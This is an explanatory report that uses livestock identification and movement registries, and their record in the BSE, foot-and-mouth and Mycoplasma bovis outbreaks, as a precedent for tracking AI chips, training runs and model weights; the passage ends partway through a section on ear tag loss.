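# Livestock identification and movement registries as a precedent for tracking AI training compute and model weights

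## What do livestock registries record, and what is their AI counterpart?

A livestock registry is an official record of farm animals, the places that keep them and their movements between those places. Every European Union member state must run one for cattle, sheep, goats and pigs, and Britain, which inherited the EU's rules, still does. The main purpose is disease control. According to the European Commission's *Identification and registration of certain kept terrestrial animals*, the records help animal health authorities to trace animals and apply control measures quickly. Authorities can trace an animal back to where it came from, and forward to where it and its contacts went.

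People who work on AI governance have proposed similar records for the chips that train AI models, and some laws already require developers to report on large training runs. Farm registries offer useful experience because they are large and auditors have had decades to find out where they go wrong. Keepers in England alone reported around 21 million livestock movements in 2002–03, according to the National Audit Office's *Identifying and Tracking Livestock in England* (2003). No detailed comparison of farm and AI registries seems to have been published, so the parallels between them have to be justified by argument.

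### The four parts of the cattle system

The legal definition reproduced by EU Monitor gives the cattle system four parts: ear tags, computer databases, animal passports, and a register on each holding. A holding is a registered place where livestock live or pass through, such as a farm, a market or a slaughterhouse. The duties fall on the keeper, meaning any person or business responsible for the animals, whether or not they own them. This includes anyone responsible only temporarily, such as in transit or at a market.

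The ear tag carries the animal's number. The cattle passport is an official document for one animal, which in Britain lists its tag number, age, sex, breed, mother's number, and past and present keepers. The holding register is the keeper's own log of births, deaths and movements at one place. The central database holds the government's record of much the same facts for every animal in the country.

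Several records therefore hold the same facts, and different parties keep them. The tag stays on the animal, the passport travels in the lorry, the farm keeps the register in its office and the state keeps the database. An inspector who finds a cow whose tag does not match her passport, or a passport for a cow that the database places on another farm, can tell that something is wrong even without knowing which record is correct. Officials call a report that conflicts with the database an anomaly.

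### One calf, from tag to slaughter

Before a beef calf is born on an English farm, its keeper buys official tags, which the supplier registers against the farm's holding number and herd mark. According to *What to do after a calf is born*, the government's guidance for England and Wales, the keeper must fit a tag in each ear before the calf is 21 days old, though a dairy calf must have its first tag within 36 hours of birth. The main tag is yellow and shows a crown, the letters UK, the herd mark and a six-digit number. The Scottish Government's *Livestock identification and traceability* explains that one digit in the full number is a check digit, which a formula derives from the other digits so that a computer can catch many copying errors.

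A keeper must register a calf's birth with the British Cattle Movement Service, which runs the central database for England and Wales, by the time the calf is 27 days old. The Service then issues a free passport, without which the calf cannot leave the farm or enter the food chain. Under the Scottish rules, an animal registered late must stay on its holding for life, except for a licensed final journey to disposal or disease sampling, and can be used only for milking and breeding.

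If the keeper later sells the animal through a market, *Record and report cattle movements*, the companion guidance, requires the seller to sign and date the passport before the animal leaves, enter the departure in the holding register within 36 hours, and report an "off" movement to the Service within three days. The market reports that the animal passed through. The buyer signs the passport, updates their own holding register and reports an "on" movement, within the same time limits. Markets may send the farmers' reports, but each keeper remains legally responsible for their report arriving on time.

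One sale can therefore produce reports from three parties. When the National Audit Office examined the English procedure in 2003, neither seller nor buyer had to name the other, so the database recorded an animal's complete journey only if every party had reported its own part. Scottish markets report all four movements in a sale themselves: off the seller's farm, on to the market, off the market, and on to the buyer's farm.

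Every animal that legally enters the food chain is checked against its paperwork at a slaughterhouse. The keeper, or the slaughterhouse on the keeper's behalf, reports the animal's departure, and the passport travels with the animal. In the procedure that the National Audit Office described, the slaughterhouse could accept the animal only if its tags and passport matched, and inspectors checked its age again by looking at its teeth. The slaughterhouse then added the slaughter details to the passport and posted it back to the Service.

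### Why governments made it compulsory

Britain first required cattle to be identified in 1953, long before it had a database, as part of the effort to eradicate bovine tuberculosis. Since 1960 every farmer has also had to record animals moving on and off the premises. Tracing a particular cow's calves was slow when these records were on paper and spread across tens of thousands of farms.

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, made that question urgent. Britain had nearly 37,000 cases in 1992, and in March 1996 the British government announced that people might be able to catch it. Consumers lost confidence in beef, and the EU banned British beef exports, which had averaged over 300,000 tonnes a year and brought in around £650 million. That June the EU's governments made "an effective animal identification and movement recording system"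 a condition for lifting the ban, and Britain introduced cattle passports the next month.

The EU then put the same duty on all its members. *Council Regulation (EC) No 820/97* (1997) set up a common system for identifying and registering cattle, and required national databases to be fully operational by the end of 1999. Britain opened its Cattle Tracing System in September 1998, and limited beef exports restarted in August 1999. The EU's Court of Auditors, whose findings are summarised in the European Parliament's *Beef* (2004), found that the four countries with the largest herds (Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom) had all set up their systems more than two years late. Britain's database did not cover cattle born before 1996 until January 2001.

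This history matters for the AI comparison in two ways. First, the export ban gave the government and the beef trade a large and immediate financial reason to build a registry, and no close equivalent exists for AI chips. Second, the designers were planning for BSE, a slow disease. The facts that matter for it are an animal's age, its mother and the farms where it ate, and a record that arrives a week late is still useful. Nobody expected the databases to control fast epidemics such as foot-and-mouth disease, but they had to be used for that in 2001.

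### The rules now in force

The EU regulates livestock identification and movement under the Animal Health Law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/429* (European Parliament and Council, 2016), which has applied since April 2021. Its part on *Registration, Approval, Traceability and Movements* requires cattle keepers to identify each animal by physical means and report every movement, birth and death to the national database.

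The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2035* (2019) requires a tag in each ear and lets an electronic identifier replace one of them. It also requires the database to record the animal's code, each holding's identification number and its operator's name and address, the origin, destination and dates of every movement, and the date of death, loss or slaughter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/520* (2021) gives keepers at most 20 days from birth to fit the tags and at most seven days to report an event, and each country may set shorter periods. As exceptions, a country may allow 14 days for reporting moves to mountain pasture and up to nine months for tagging calves in isolated herds that have little contact with people.

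EU law now requires an identification document, or passport, only for cattle that move between member states, and waives it if the two countries exchange the data through a recognised electronic system. Countries may keep national passports for cattle that stay within their borders. Great Britain still requires a passport for all cattle born there since July 1996, even those that never leave their farm.

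British deadlines are shorter than the EU maximum. Keepers in England, Wales and Scotland have three days to report a movement. They must also update their holding register within 36 hours in England and Wales, or 48 hours in Scotland. Scotland has issued its own passports since October 2021 through a separate database, ScotEID.

Most British cattle tags are still plastic labels that a person reads by eye and copies out. In June 2025 Defra, the ministry responsible for farming in England, announced in *Electronic ID for Cattle mandatory in step forward for UK biosecurity* that from 2027 all newborn calves would need electronic tags, which a handheld or fixed reader can scan as the animal walks past. Wider changes to registration and reporting were to start in summer 2026. A year later, Case (2026) reported in *Defra delays cattle traceability overhaul to 2027* that the ministry had postponed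 the overhaul to mid-2027 to align it with emerging UK–EU arrangements.

The replacement database is also still in preparation. FarmingUK's *New cattle reporting system clears key hurdle ahead of 2027 rollout* (2026), published in October, reported that the project had passed an early government assessment, seven months after the wider programme received a red rating for its chances of delivery. Keepers will continue using the old system until the new one has reached all of them, and cattle with conventional tags will not need new ones. The Welsh Government also expects to require electronic tags for newborn calves in 2027. Northern Ireland's agriculture department introduced electronic cattle tags earlier, on a voluntary basis, from 7 September 2026 (DAERA, 2026).

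### Pigs do not work like cattle

Most pigs have no individual number or file. Under EU rules, a pig has an ear tag or tattoo showing the registration number of a holding, usually the one where it was born, so ten thousand pigs from one farm can carry the same mark. The British equivalent is the herd mark. When pigs move, the database records how many went, from where, to where and on what dates. With this system, called batch identification, an official who finds a sick pig at a slaughterhouse can learn which farm marked it and which consignments left that farm, but cannot look up that pig's individual history.

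EU countries may let pigs move unmarked between holdings that form a single supply chain within one country, provided that the arrangements still ensure full traceability. The pigs are then marked at the last holding, before they leave the chain.

The reasons are mostly practical. A pig is worth far less than a cow, so the cost of a numbered tag and an individual file takes a bigger share of its value. Pigs usually move few times and in groups, from a breeding unit to a fattening unit and then to slaughter, so a head count records their movements quite well. They also chew each other's ears and ear tags. The National Audit Office's figures for 2002 show that England had about 4.6 million pigs at any one time and some 9 million new ones each year, which implies an average life of roughly six months. The same calculation for cattle (5.5 million animals, about 2 million new ones a year) gives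 nearly three years, which is long enough for an animal to have several owners.

The designer of any registry has to decide separately how finely to identify items and how finely to record their movements. In 2003, for example, English farmers had to identify each new lamb individually, but the movement system still recorded sheep only by the batch.

### Chips, training runs and weights

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. In a training run, computers feed the model many examples, measure how far each output is from the target, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months.

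The arithmetic is simple, but there is too much of it for ordinary processors to do quickly enough. Developers therefore use AI chips, specialised processors that carry out many multiplications at once. A single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, and many developers rent time on chips owned by cloud companies.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one actually performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the run uses roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when nobody can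 be sure what the finished model will be able to do. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

A training run produces a file of weights. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. They can also train it further to produce a new model at a small fraction of the original cost.

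### A search for precedents

The idea of a chip registry is some years old. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, asked for precedents for such a registry in a forum post, *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*. O'Keefe had in mind a regime in which each regulated chip would have its own number and holders would declare to regulators in real time who had which chip, with penalties for undeclared or unauthorised transfers. The post lists nuclear material and weapons components, firearms, some financial instruments, cars and real estate as known precedents. Readers added controlled drugs in pharmacies, aircraft and ship hulls, ingredients for explosives, large sums of cash, and designer clothing. Neither the post nor its replies mention livestock.

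That is a little surprising, because cattle do well on O'Keefe's criteria. By those criteria, an ideal precedent covers a physical object that is economically important and dual-use (useful for both harmless and dangerous purposes). Current ownership and every transfer must be registered, with penalties for failing to do so. Cattle are physical and valuable, and keepers must report every transfer or they can face movement restrictions, lower subsidies or prosecution.

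The comparison with livestock is weak in two respects. First, a cattle registry records keepers, who may not be owners. The keeper of a rented chip is the cloud company, so a chip registry built on the same model would identify that company but not the customer using the chip to train a model. Second, cattle are not dual-use. Some farmers cheat, but no foreign government has a strategic interest in concealing British cattle, so controls on nuclear material are a better guide to dealing with determined opponents. Livestock registries do show how to track millions of items that many private keepers hold and routinely trade. They also suggest some caution about "real time" tracking, since British cattle keepers still have three days to report a movement.

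### What corresponds to what

The table pairs the main elements of the cattle system with their nearest AI equivalents. A counterpart counts as good only if it could serve the same purpose in a registry.

| Cattle system | AI chip | Training run | Copy of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | One chip, a physical object in one place at a time | The run, which is an event and not an object | One copy of the file, identical to all the others |
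| Ear tag | Serial number, printed on the hardware or stored in it | **No good counterpart.** A developer can give the run a number, but nothing physical carries it | **No good counterpart.** A digital fingerprint identifies the contents, so every exact copy has the same one |
| Holding | Data centre, warehouse or reseller's premises | The data centre or centres whose chips do the work | Any server or drive that stores the file |
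| Movement | Sale, shipment or transfer between sites | **No good counterpart.** Work can shift between sites, but nothing changes hands | **No good counterpart.** Sending a copy leaves the original where it was |
| Slaughter | Scrapping, though no chip has to pass an inspector on the way out | **No good counterpart.** A run ends by producing something new | **No good counterpart.** Deleting one copy proves nothing about the rest |

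Chips are the strongest AI counterpart to livestock. A chip is far more like a cow than a pig because it is expensive, lasts for years, and may change hands several times. The reasons for tracking pigs by the batch mostly don't apply to chips. Chips do travel in groups, mounted in servers, but a registry that numbered only the servers would miss a chip that someone removed. Chips are also easier than cattle to register at the start of life. Calves are born on farms all over the country, and the state learns of them only when a farmer reports the birth, while advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories that could register each one before it left.

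The end of a chip's life is harder to record than the end of an animal's. A farmer who wants to be paid for beef must bring the animal and its passport to a licensed slaughterhouse, and this step exposes many earlier mistakes in the records. There is no equivalent step for an old chip, which its holder can resell, store or report as scrap. Unless the rules require proof of destruction, the registry must rely on the holder's report.

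A training run is an event, so it fits badly in a registry of things. It is more like an animal's birth than the animal itself, because it happens at a certain time and at known places, under somebody's responsibility, and produces something new. A birth registration is a fair model for what a developer might file, with the date, place, responsible party and, if the run started from an existing model, the parent model. The British database was built around the parent field because its designers wanted to find the offspring of cows with BSE. A regulator who discovered a dangerous flaw in a widely used model would want to find the models derived from it for much the same reason.

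Model weights are harder to track than livestock because they can be copied. A cow that arrives at one farm has left another, so a registry can check one farm's report against the other's. Sending a file creates another copy and leaves the original in place. The copy can be made within hours, at any site, and carries the same identifier as the original.

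## How well can a registry trace an animal during an outbreak?

When a vet finds an infected animal, officials trace its movements and contacts to decide which farms to close and which herds to test. They have to reach exposed animals before they infect others, so a partial list available immediately may be more useful than a complete one that arrives late.

Livestock registries have been helpful for tracing slow diseases but mostly disappointing for fast ones. A search lasting months can still be useful for BSE, which does not spread from cow to cow in a field, but foot-and-mouth disease can spread between farms within days. It is still a threat in Europe, where Germany, Hungary and Slovakia all had outbreaks in 2025.

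### Finding the calves of cows with BSE

Britain's rules on BSE required the slaughter of every calf born after 1 August 1996 to a cow with a confirmed case. This is about the easiest tracing task for a cattle database. An official searches the "mother" field of every calf's record for the sick cow's number, then looks up where those calves live now, and neither step has to be done within hours.

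The search works only if keepers copied the mother's number correctly. In the early days of the cull, according to the National Audit Office, about a fifth of the mothers' numbers in the database contained an error. Many keepers were new to the system, and some of the mistakes were trivial. The most common one arose after April 1995, when the ministry began adding leading zeros to ear tag numbers and some keepers also put zeros in front of the numbers of older cows whose tags had none. A computer search for an exact match would miss these cows, though a person would see that the two numbers meant the same animal. Inspections in 2002–03 suggested that the error rate had fallen to about 5%.

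When Britain finally added cattle born before 1996 to the database, many had already changed hands several times, and their owners often could not supply a birth date, breed or mother's identity. In 2003, the database still had no birth date for 334,000 of them. A chip registry would have the same problem at the start, because companies have already bought and resold large numbers of AI chips without reporting to anyone.

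Vets knew about the errors and used the database less than its designers had hoped. They relied on the paper passports instead. The ministry also kept its records of diseased animals in a separate veterinary system, so a vet looking for a sick cow's calves had to compare two databases and then check the farm's own records.

The timing of the decline in BSE in Britain does not support giving the registry any of the credit. By 2002 there were only about 1,000 new cases a year, a small fraction of the 1992 peak, but cases had peaked four years before Britain introduced passports and six years before it opened the database. The main cause of the epidemic was feed containing the remains of other cattle and sheep, which Britain had banned for cattle in 1988. Because the disease takes about five years to appear, the feed ban alone would be expected to produce roughly this pattern of a peak in the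 early 1990s followed by a long decline. When a parliamentary committee suggested that a computerised system might have shortened the export ban, the ministry itself doubted that it would have done so, or that it would have sped up the cull.

The registry's clearer contribution was to prove how old an animal was. Britain kept cattle over 30 months old out of the food supply, with few exceptions, because older animals were more likely to carry a dangerous amount of infection. Cattle passports gave slaughterhouses the reliable birth dates they needed to apply that rule. Exporters also had to show that their beef came from eligible animals, and officials checked this using the database and seven others. This helped restore the beef trade, which is different from stopping a disease but was a large part of why Britain had built the system.

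### Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001

The cattle database was less than three years old when foot-and-mouth disease reached Britain in 2001. The disease affected more than 10,000 farms and other premises and cost the country over £8 billion. Officials made little use of the database to trace cattle.

The database's designers accepted in their 1996 business case that vets would have to collect recent movements directly from farms and markets in a fast epidemic, but still expected it to save time on movements going back 30 days. In practice, vets who used the database only occasionally struggled to get information out of it. The data could also be five days old or more, because keepers had three days to report and about half of the reports came by post. The database proved more useful for logistics, such as planning carcass disposal and supporting claims for EU money.

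Neither pigs nor sheep had individual numbers at the time, yet officials traced pigs promptly and had enormous difficulty with sheep. This was partly because pig keepers had better records, having reported movements since an outbreak of another disease in the 1970s. Pigs are also much easier to follow, because pig companies minimise movements to limit disease, which spreads quickly through an indoor herd. Excluding moves between linked breeding and fattening units, three-quarters of pigs moved only once in their lives, straight to slaughter.

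By contrast, farmers move sheep between summer and winter grazing and between hills and lowlands, and sell many more of them through markets. An estimated two million sheep moved around Britain in the three weeks before officials knew the source of the outbreak. Market records listed the buyer, but the buyer was often a dealer who had already sold the sheep on. Some sheep were sold several times in a week, and some of those sales took place outside official markets, where nobody recorded them.

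Mixing sheep from different farms made tracing harder. Suppose a dealer buys 60 sheep from one farm, splits them into three groups and adds each group to sheep from elsewhere. An investigator then has to trace all three new groups, and any animal in them may have caught the disease. A farm mark on the ear shows where a sheep started, but not which of the three groups it joined.

The government responded partly by improving the records. From February 2002 a sheep needed an extra tag each time it left a farm, except for slaughter, so that its tags showed where it had been. The government also restricted movement. During the outbreak nobody could move livestock without a licence for each journey. Later, no animal could leave a farm for 20 days after new animals arrived, a period that the government cut to six days for cattle and sheep in March 2003. A standstill like this allows time to update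 slow records and limits how far an infection can spread before somebody notices it.

### Why several moves are so much harder than one

Arithmetic explains much of the difference between pigs and sheep. Suppose each move is recorded correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. An official can follow an animal through *k* moves using the records alone only if all *k* entries are correct, which has probability *p*ᵏ.

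| Share of moves recorded | 1 move | 3 moves | 5 moves | 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

The more often an animal moves, the more likely its record is to have a gap. If a system records 95% of moves, a sheep that moves five times has a 77% chance of a complete record. A pig that moves once has an 80% chance even if the system records only 80% of moves. British cattle data show a similar effect. In 2003, fewer than 3% of the movements in the database had an unresolved problem, but about one in eight living cattle had a gap or conflict somewhere in their history.

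If the registry has a gap, an official can still telephone the last known keeper and ask, but tracing the animal then takes days instead of minutes and depends on the keeper's memory and honesty.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a keeper who forgets to report one sale has probably forgotten others. In an extreme case, 80% of keepers report everything, 20% report nothing, and each group trades only within itself. The average reporting rate is still 80%, but 80% of five-move chains are fully traceable instead of 33%. Clustering therefore improves the average result, but it concentrates all the failures among the keepers who report nothing. If the disease reaches that group, it can spread from farm to farm without any record.

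The farms and dealers involved in an outbreak are probably not a random sample. A dealer who trades every week and keeps careless records will tend to spread more disease than an average farmer and leave more gaps in the registry. A registry's overall recording rate can therefore overstate how well it will trace animals during an outbreak.

### New Zealand and *Mycoplasma bovis*

New Zealand has the best-documented recent test of a cattle registry. In July 2017 a dairy herd in South Canterbury tested positive for *Mycoplasma bovis*, a bacterium that causes illness in cattle and had never been found in the country. In May 2018 the government and the cattle industry decided to eradicate it, which no country had done.

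The bacterium spreads mostly when farmers move infected cattle or feed calves infected milk. It can live in an animal for a long and unpredictable time without causing symptoms, and the available tests missed many infected animals. Investigators therefore had to find every farm that had received cattle or milk from an infected farm, rather than wait for cows to fall ill.

New Zealand had a national database for tracing livestock, the National Animal Identification and Tracing system (NAIT), which records individual cattle and deer. Roger Paskin, a veterinary consultant whom the dairy industry commissioned to review the outbreak response, considered it well designed. But he explained in *Mycoplasma bovis in New Zealand* that farmers had not reported many of the movements on and off infected farms. Staff had to reconstruct them from the records of farmers and stock agents, and often from farmers'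 memories.

Finding the other farm took further work. To restrict a farm, officials needed the livestock owner's name, the address and the boundaries of the land. New Zealand had some of this information in at least three databases that did not exchange data, and the entries were often years out of date. One staff member told a later review that they had arrived at a farm to find that the registered owner had died five years earlier.

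#### The backlog of 2019

Each infected farm could produce 100 to 150 traces, which were movements to or from other farms that staff had to follow up. Staff listed the traces, phoned the farmers, and met to decide which farms to restrict and test. Field teams then took two sets of samples three weeks apart, and the results usually took about five weeks.

The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Report on Mycoplasma bovis casing and liaison backlog* describes how new cases began to arrive in late 2018 faster than staff could deal with them. The ministry's leadership learned how serious the backlog was only in April 2019. Officials first counted 666 farms waiting for a call, then told the programme's governors a week later that there were 1,100. In May, the ministry's Chief Science Adviser searched the database and found that the correct number had been about 1,450. Before the second count, staff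 had moved more than 300 farms rated high risk to a routine list.

The adviser consulted disease experts and proposed that officials restrict or start testing the most urgent farms within one month of confirming the infection they were linked to, and the rest within four months. By that standard, 882 of the 1,481 outstanding traces were late.

Poor movement records explain only part of this. Paskin mainly blamed the lack of a shared system for managing the work. Teams kept their lists in separate spreadsheets, so no manager could see how many farms were waiting at each stage. Regular reports used to give these numbers, but they apparently stopped when the epidemiologists left the programme. Farmers, vets and field staff said they had been warning headquarters for months. The programme also had too few staff. A team of four could work through about ten traces a week, so Paskin estimated that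 the 644 most pressing ones needed nearly 260 weeks of one person's time. The ministry added staff and had dealt with more than 700 urgent and high-risk farms by the end of May.

Even a perfect movement database would have produced a long list of farms to call. The agency that runs a registry therefore has to be able to act on a hundred leads at once, perhaps after years with almost none.

#### How far behind the disease were they?

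In October 2019, the programme's technical advisers described the consequences in *Report of the Mycoplasma bovis technical advisory group (TAG)* (Browning, Caswell and colleagues, 2019). They reported that an average of ten months had passed between a farm becoming infected and being restricted from moving animals, with some cases taking two years or more. During that time, an infected farm had sent animals elsewhere an average of 27 times, and in some cases up to 200 times. The advisers thought the disease might have been spreading faster than the response.

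The same arithmetic applies to this kind of forward tracing. If each move has a 97% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the chance that the registry holds all 27 is 44%. At 80%, it is about one in 400. Most of the 27 movements will not have carried the infection, so a missing record may not matter, but officials cannot know which movements are safe to miss.

Browning and colleagues divided the delay into stages and were most concerned about the first, between a farm's infection and the moment when anyone had reason to suspect it. A registry can shorten this stage only for farms with a recorded link to a known case, so the programme relied on milk testing to find the others. Dairy companies collect each farm's milk in a bulk tank, so one sample can show whether a herd is likely to be infected, regardless of what its keeper has reported.

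One such test led to a farm with especially bad records. According to *The Mycoplasma bovis Programme* (Shadbolt, Saunders and colleagues, 2021), officials could not tell where the farm's animals had come from or gone, so they placed movement restrictions on 47 connected farms and tested another 29. This cost the programme over NZ$850,000, in addition to the cost to the farmers. The case illustrates clustered failure, and most of the burden fell on people other than the keeper who had caused it.

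#### Where eradication stands

The programme recovered after it hired more vets and epidemiologists, moved decisions back to regional offices and introduced a shared database for managing cases. The government also enforced the reporting rules more strictly. By July 2021 the programme had culled about 172,000 cattle and confirmed infection on 267 farms. A second strain appeared on a dairy farm in June 2022, most likely from imported bull semen. Tracing and testing showed that it had not spread to other farms, according to the *Mycoplasma bovis national operational plan* of OSPRI, the industry-owned body that runs NAIT. OSPRI also took over the daily work of eradication in late 2023.

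The last known transmission of *Mycoplasma bovis* between cattle in New Zealand was on 7 September 2023, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Finish line in sight in Mycoplasma bovis eradication*. The eradication programme entered its final phase in December 2025 and aims to declare the country free of the disease by June 2028, according to AgNavigator's *End in sight* (2025). OSPRI's *Latest Mycoplasma bovis programme statistics* show 282 farms with confirmed infections since 2017, none of them still active in January 2026. The ten-year programme costs NZ$870 million, compared with an estimated NZ$1.3 billion in lost production over the first decade if the disease had become permanent.

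New Zealand therefore looks likely to succeed even though it started with a badly incomplete registry. This was possible because the disease was slow and the milk tests did not depend on anyone's reports. Shadbolt and colleagues warned that the same weaknesses would be much more serious with foot-and-mouth disease, which also infects sheep, pigs and goats, none of which NAIT covered. They recommended measuring how many affected animals officials could trace within 48 hours.

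### Timing a trace before the outbreak

Australia already runs tests of this kind. In June 2016 staff picked 60 sheep and goats at random from farms, markets, export depots and slaughterhouses, and emailed their tag details to state officials, who had to respond as if to a real outbreak. Animal Health Australia's *Sheep Catcher II Summary* (2017) gives the results alongside those of a similar 2007 exercise. As in the chain calculation above, a single break made the whole trace a failure. The full results of a 2018 cattle exercise are not public, but the Australian farming news site Sheep Central reported headline figures.

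| What officials had to find | Sheep and goats, 2007 | Sheep and goats, 2016 | Cattle, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the animal had been in the past 30 days, within 24 hours | 62% | 90% | 98% |
| Every animal exposed through those places, within 24 hours | 46% | 50% | Not published |
| Everywhere the animal had lived | 86% (14 days allowed) | 97% (14 days allowed) | 91% (48 hours allowed) |
| Every animal it had lived alongside, within 21 days | 34% | 50% | Not published |

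In the sheep exercises, officials got much better at finding where one animal had been, but hardly improved at finding, within 24 hours, the animals exposed to it. Stopping an epidemic depends on the second task, which is also far bigger. In 2016, tracing the animals' own movements over 30 days led to 99 properties, but tracing their contacts led to more than 12,000 properties and a million animals. Lifetime contacts came to nearly 28 million animals, too many for an official to know where to go first.

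The work also took 127 staff for 60 animals, according to Farmonline, which obtained a leaked copy of the full report. Most of Australia then tracked sheep by the group, using ear tags read by eye and paper declarations from sellers. Traces failed because sellers had left declarations incomplete or farms had not kept them, because markets had split groups that slaughterhouses then killed over several days, and because animals had crossed state borders. Sheep that had received an extra tag at each sale were easier to trace, though there were only 11.

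Australian cattle have electronic tags and individual movement records, which seem to make tracing much faster. Victoria's chief vet, Charles Milne, told a farming conference that officials had traced the premises connected with 300 cattle within 24 hours after a real disease scare, Sheep Central reported. He thought tracing the 14 sheep assigned to the state in the 2016 exercise might take more than 13 days. Victoria has since made electronic tags compulsory for sheep. According to the chair of the industry body responsible for the cattle exercises, the state then ran a test in which sheep were traced about as well as cattle, though this account is second-hand.

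The evidence from the United States is thinner. The Department of Agriculture's animal health agency, APHIS, has timed how long states take to answer standard tracing questions, and its *ADT Assessment Executive Summary* reports that the times have fallen. Since November 2024, a federal rule (APHIS 2024) has required new official tags to be electronically readable for cattle that need them to cross state lines. The Utah Department of Agriculture and Food's *EID Info for Vets* says the change should cut tracing from days to hours. That is plausible given the Australian results, but it is only an expectation. Electronic readers prevent copying errors and save typing, but they don't capture a sale if nobody scans the animal.

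Northern Ireland shows how much tracing depends on record-keeping. In 2003 its cattle still had ordinary tags, but within minutes of a confirmed case its database could list the at-risk animals and the tests they needed. The National Audit Office attributed this partly to Northern Ireland keeping disease and movement records in one system, while the rest of the UK kept them apart. The other reason it gave was that government staff recorded movements at the markets, after checking that each animal belonged to the seller's herd. An animal could not leave until the buyer had notified the staff. As a result, the records were nearly up to date, and staff caught many errors before the animal left the market.

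All these times make the systems look somewhat better than they are. Australia's time is counted from when the state's chief vet learns of the disease, while much of New Zealand's ten months passed before anyone knew that a farm was infected. An Australian trace can also finish within 24 hours and still miss the animal's latest move, because the rules allow up to two days for reporting information (Meat & Livestock Australia, *Global Review of Livestock Traceability Systems*, 2024).

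### How fast would an AI trace have to be?

The nearest AI equivalent of an outbreak is the discovery that something controlled has gone where it should not be. The two most important cases seem to be diversion, in which AI chips reach a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them, and the theft of a powerful model's weights. These cases require tracing at very different speeds.

Suppose inspectors find 200 restricted chips in a data centre in a country barred from receiving them. They would want to trace the chips back to the company that released them, and then find the rest of the chips that company bought. Chips take days to ship and longer to install, and training a large model on them then takes weeks or months. An official who wants to stop the rest of the consignment at a border has a few days at most. One who wants to interrupt a 90-day training run has longer, because a month-long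 trace would still leave two-thirds of the run unfinished. A ten-month delay, as in New Zealand, would allow enough time for three such runs.

Chips are therefore closer in speed to *Mycoplasma bovis* than to foot-and-mouth disease, so a registry with records a few days old could be useful. How easily chips could be traced would depend on how they are sold. Chips that go from the factory to a server maker and then to a large cloud company move about as simply as pigs. Chips that pass through distributors and brokers in several countries are more like sheep, because dealers split and mix consignments along the way. Individual serial numbers would help trace chips from mixed consignments, but only if each seller recorded them.

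The chain calculation is too optimistic for chip diversion, however. Farmers mostly fail to report because they are busy or careless, while smugglers do it on purpose and will look for the point in the chain where reporting is easiest to evade. A registry might therefore record 99% of legitimate sales but almost none of the diverted ones. It could still identify the last company that admitted to having the chips, which would give investigators a place to start. They would also need a way to detect missing chips that, like New Zealand's milk tests, does not depend on the holder's report. Location verification, meaning technical or physical checks that a chip is where its holder says it is, could do this.

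Regulators could borrow the standstill too. A rule that buyers must keep new chips for, say, six months before reselling them would shorten resale chains and give inspectors time to visit. It should have little effect on most cloud companies, because they buy chips to use them, but it would be a serious burden for honest brokers. It would not stop a buyer willing to break the law, but a chip that disappeared during the standstill would immediately be suspicious.

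Investigators would have much less time to trace stolen weights, because a thief can copy the file again within hours and will not report the movement. Even Australia's 24-hour standard for cattle would probably be too slow, and meeting it depends on having a record of each transfer. Tracing back is feasible, since the developer's access logs might show how the file got out and who took it. Tracing forward to every later copy would mean searching computers whose owners have no duty to cooperate. For weights, the useful part of the foot-and-mouth response is the licence that farmers needed before each journey, because it allowed authorities to control movements before they happened.

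## What happens when a tag is lost, removed or swapped?

Tracing an animal starts with reading the number on its ear tag. If the tag has fallen out, the animal's history is still in the database, but an official can't tell from looking at the animal which record belongs to it. If somebody has moved the tag to another animal, the official finds a complete record for the wrong animal. A swapped tag is more dangerous than a lost one, because an official can at least see when a tag is missing.

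Accidental loss and fraud need different remedies. Stronger tags, careful fitting and a second tag in the other ear reduce accidental loss. They do little to stop a farmer who wants to change an animal's identity, because the farmer can remove both tags.

### How often tags fall out

Adult cattle seem to lose about one tag in 20 each year. Irish keepers replaced an average of 4.6% of all official cattle tags a year over three years, according to figures published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2015). Scotland's Rural College surveyed 100 livestock keepers and found an average replacement rate of just over 4% a year in adult beef cattle (SRUC, *Ear Tag Loss and Retention*). Both figures count replacements, so they miss lost tags that keepers never replaced. *Branding Practices on Four Dairies in Kantale, Sri Lanka* cites a loss of 18% over four years for electronic tags in mature Canadian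 cows, or a little under 5% a year.

In a field trial in Montana, researchers fitted 4,316 cows on four ranches with one of five types of electronic tag, then checked them about once a year for two to five years. In the first year, 1.4% of the tags fell out or stopped working, in the second year 1.6%, and in the third 3.7%. Only one ranch continued into the fourth and fifth years, when the rate was about 5%.

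Tags probably do wear out with age, but that last ranch was unusual. It used two models, and after five years 36% of the heavier one had failed, compared with 4% of the lighter one, though the two had performed about equally well on the other ranches. The ranch had put its tags at the top of the ear because other tags already occupied the normal position. The plastic studs holding the tags had deteriorated and let them slip out without tearing the ears. The researchers suspected that the position had put more strain on the studs, but they had not set out to test positions, so this is only a likely explanation.

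Cows lose tags much more often on some dairy farms. *Long-term survival of flag eartags on an Israeli dairy farm* (Seroussi, Yakobson and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial that began with 900 cows on one farm and ran for more than three years. The best yearly retention rate was 89%, while the researchers had expected 98%. They blamed the design of the tags and of the feeding area, where slits in the yokes could catch a tag as the cow pulled her head out.

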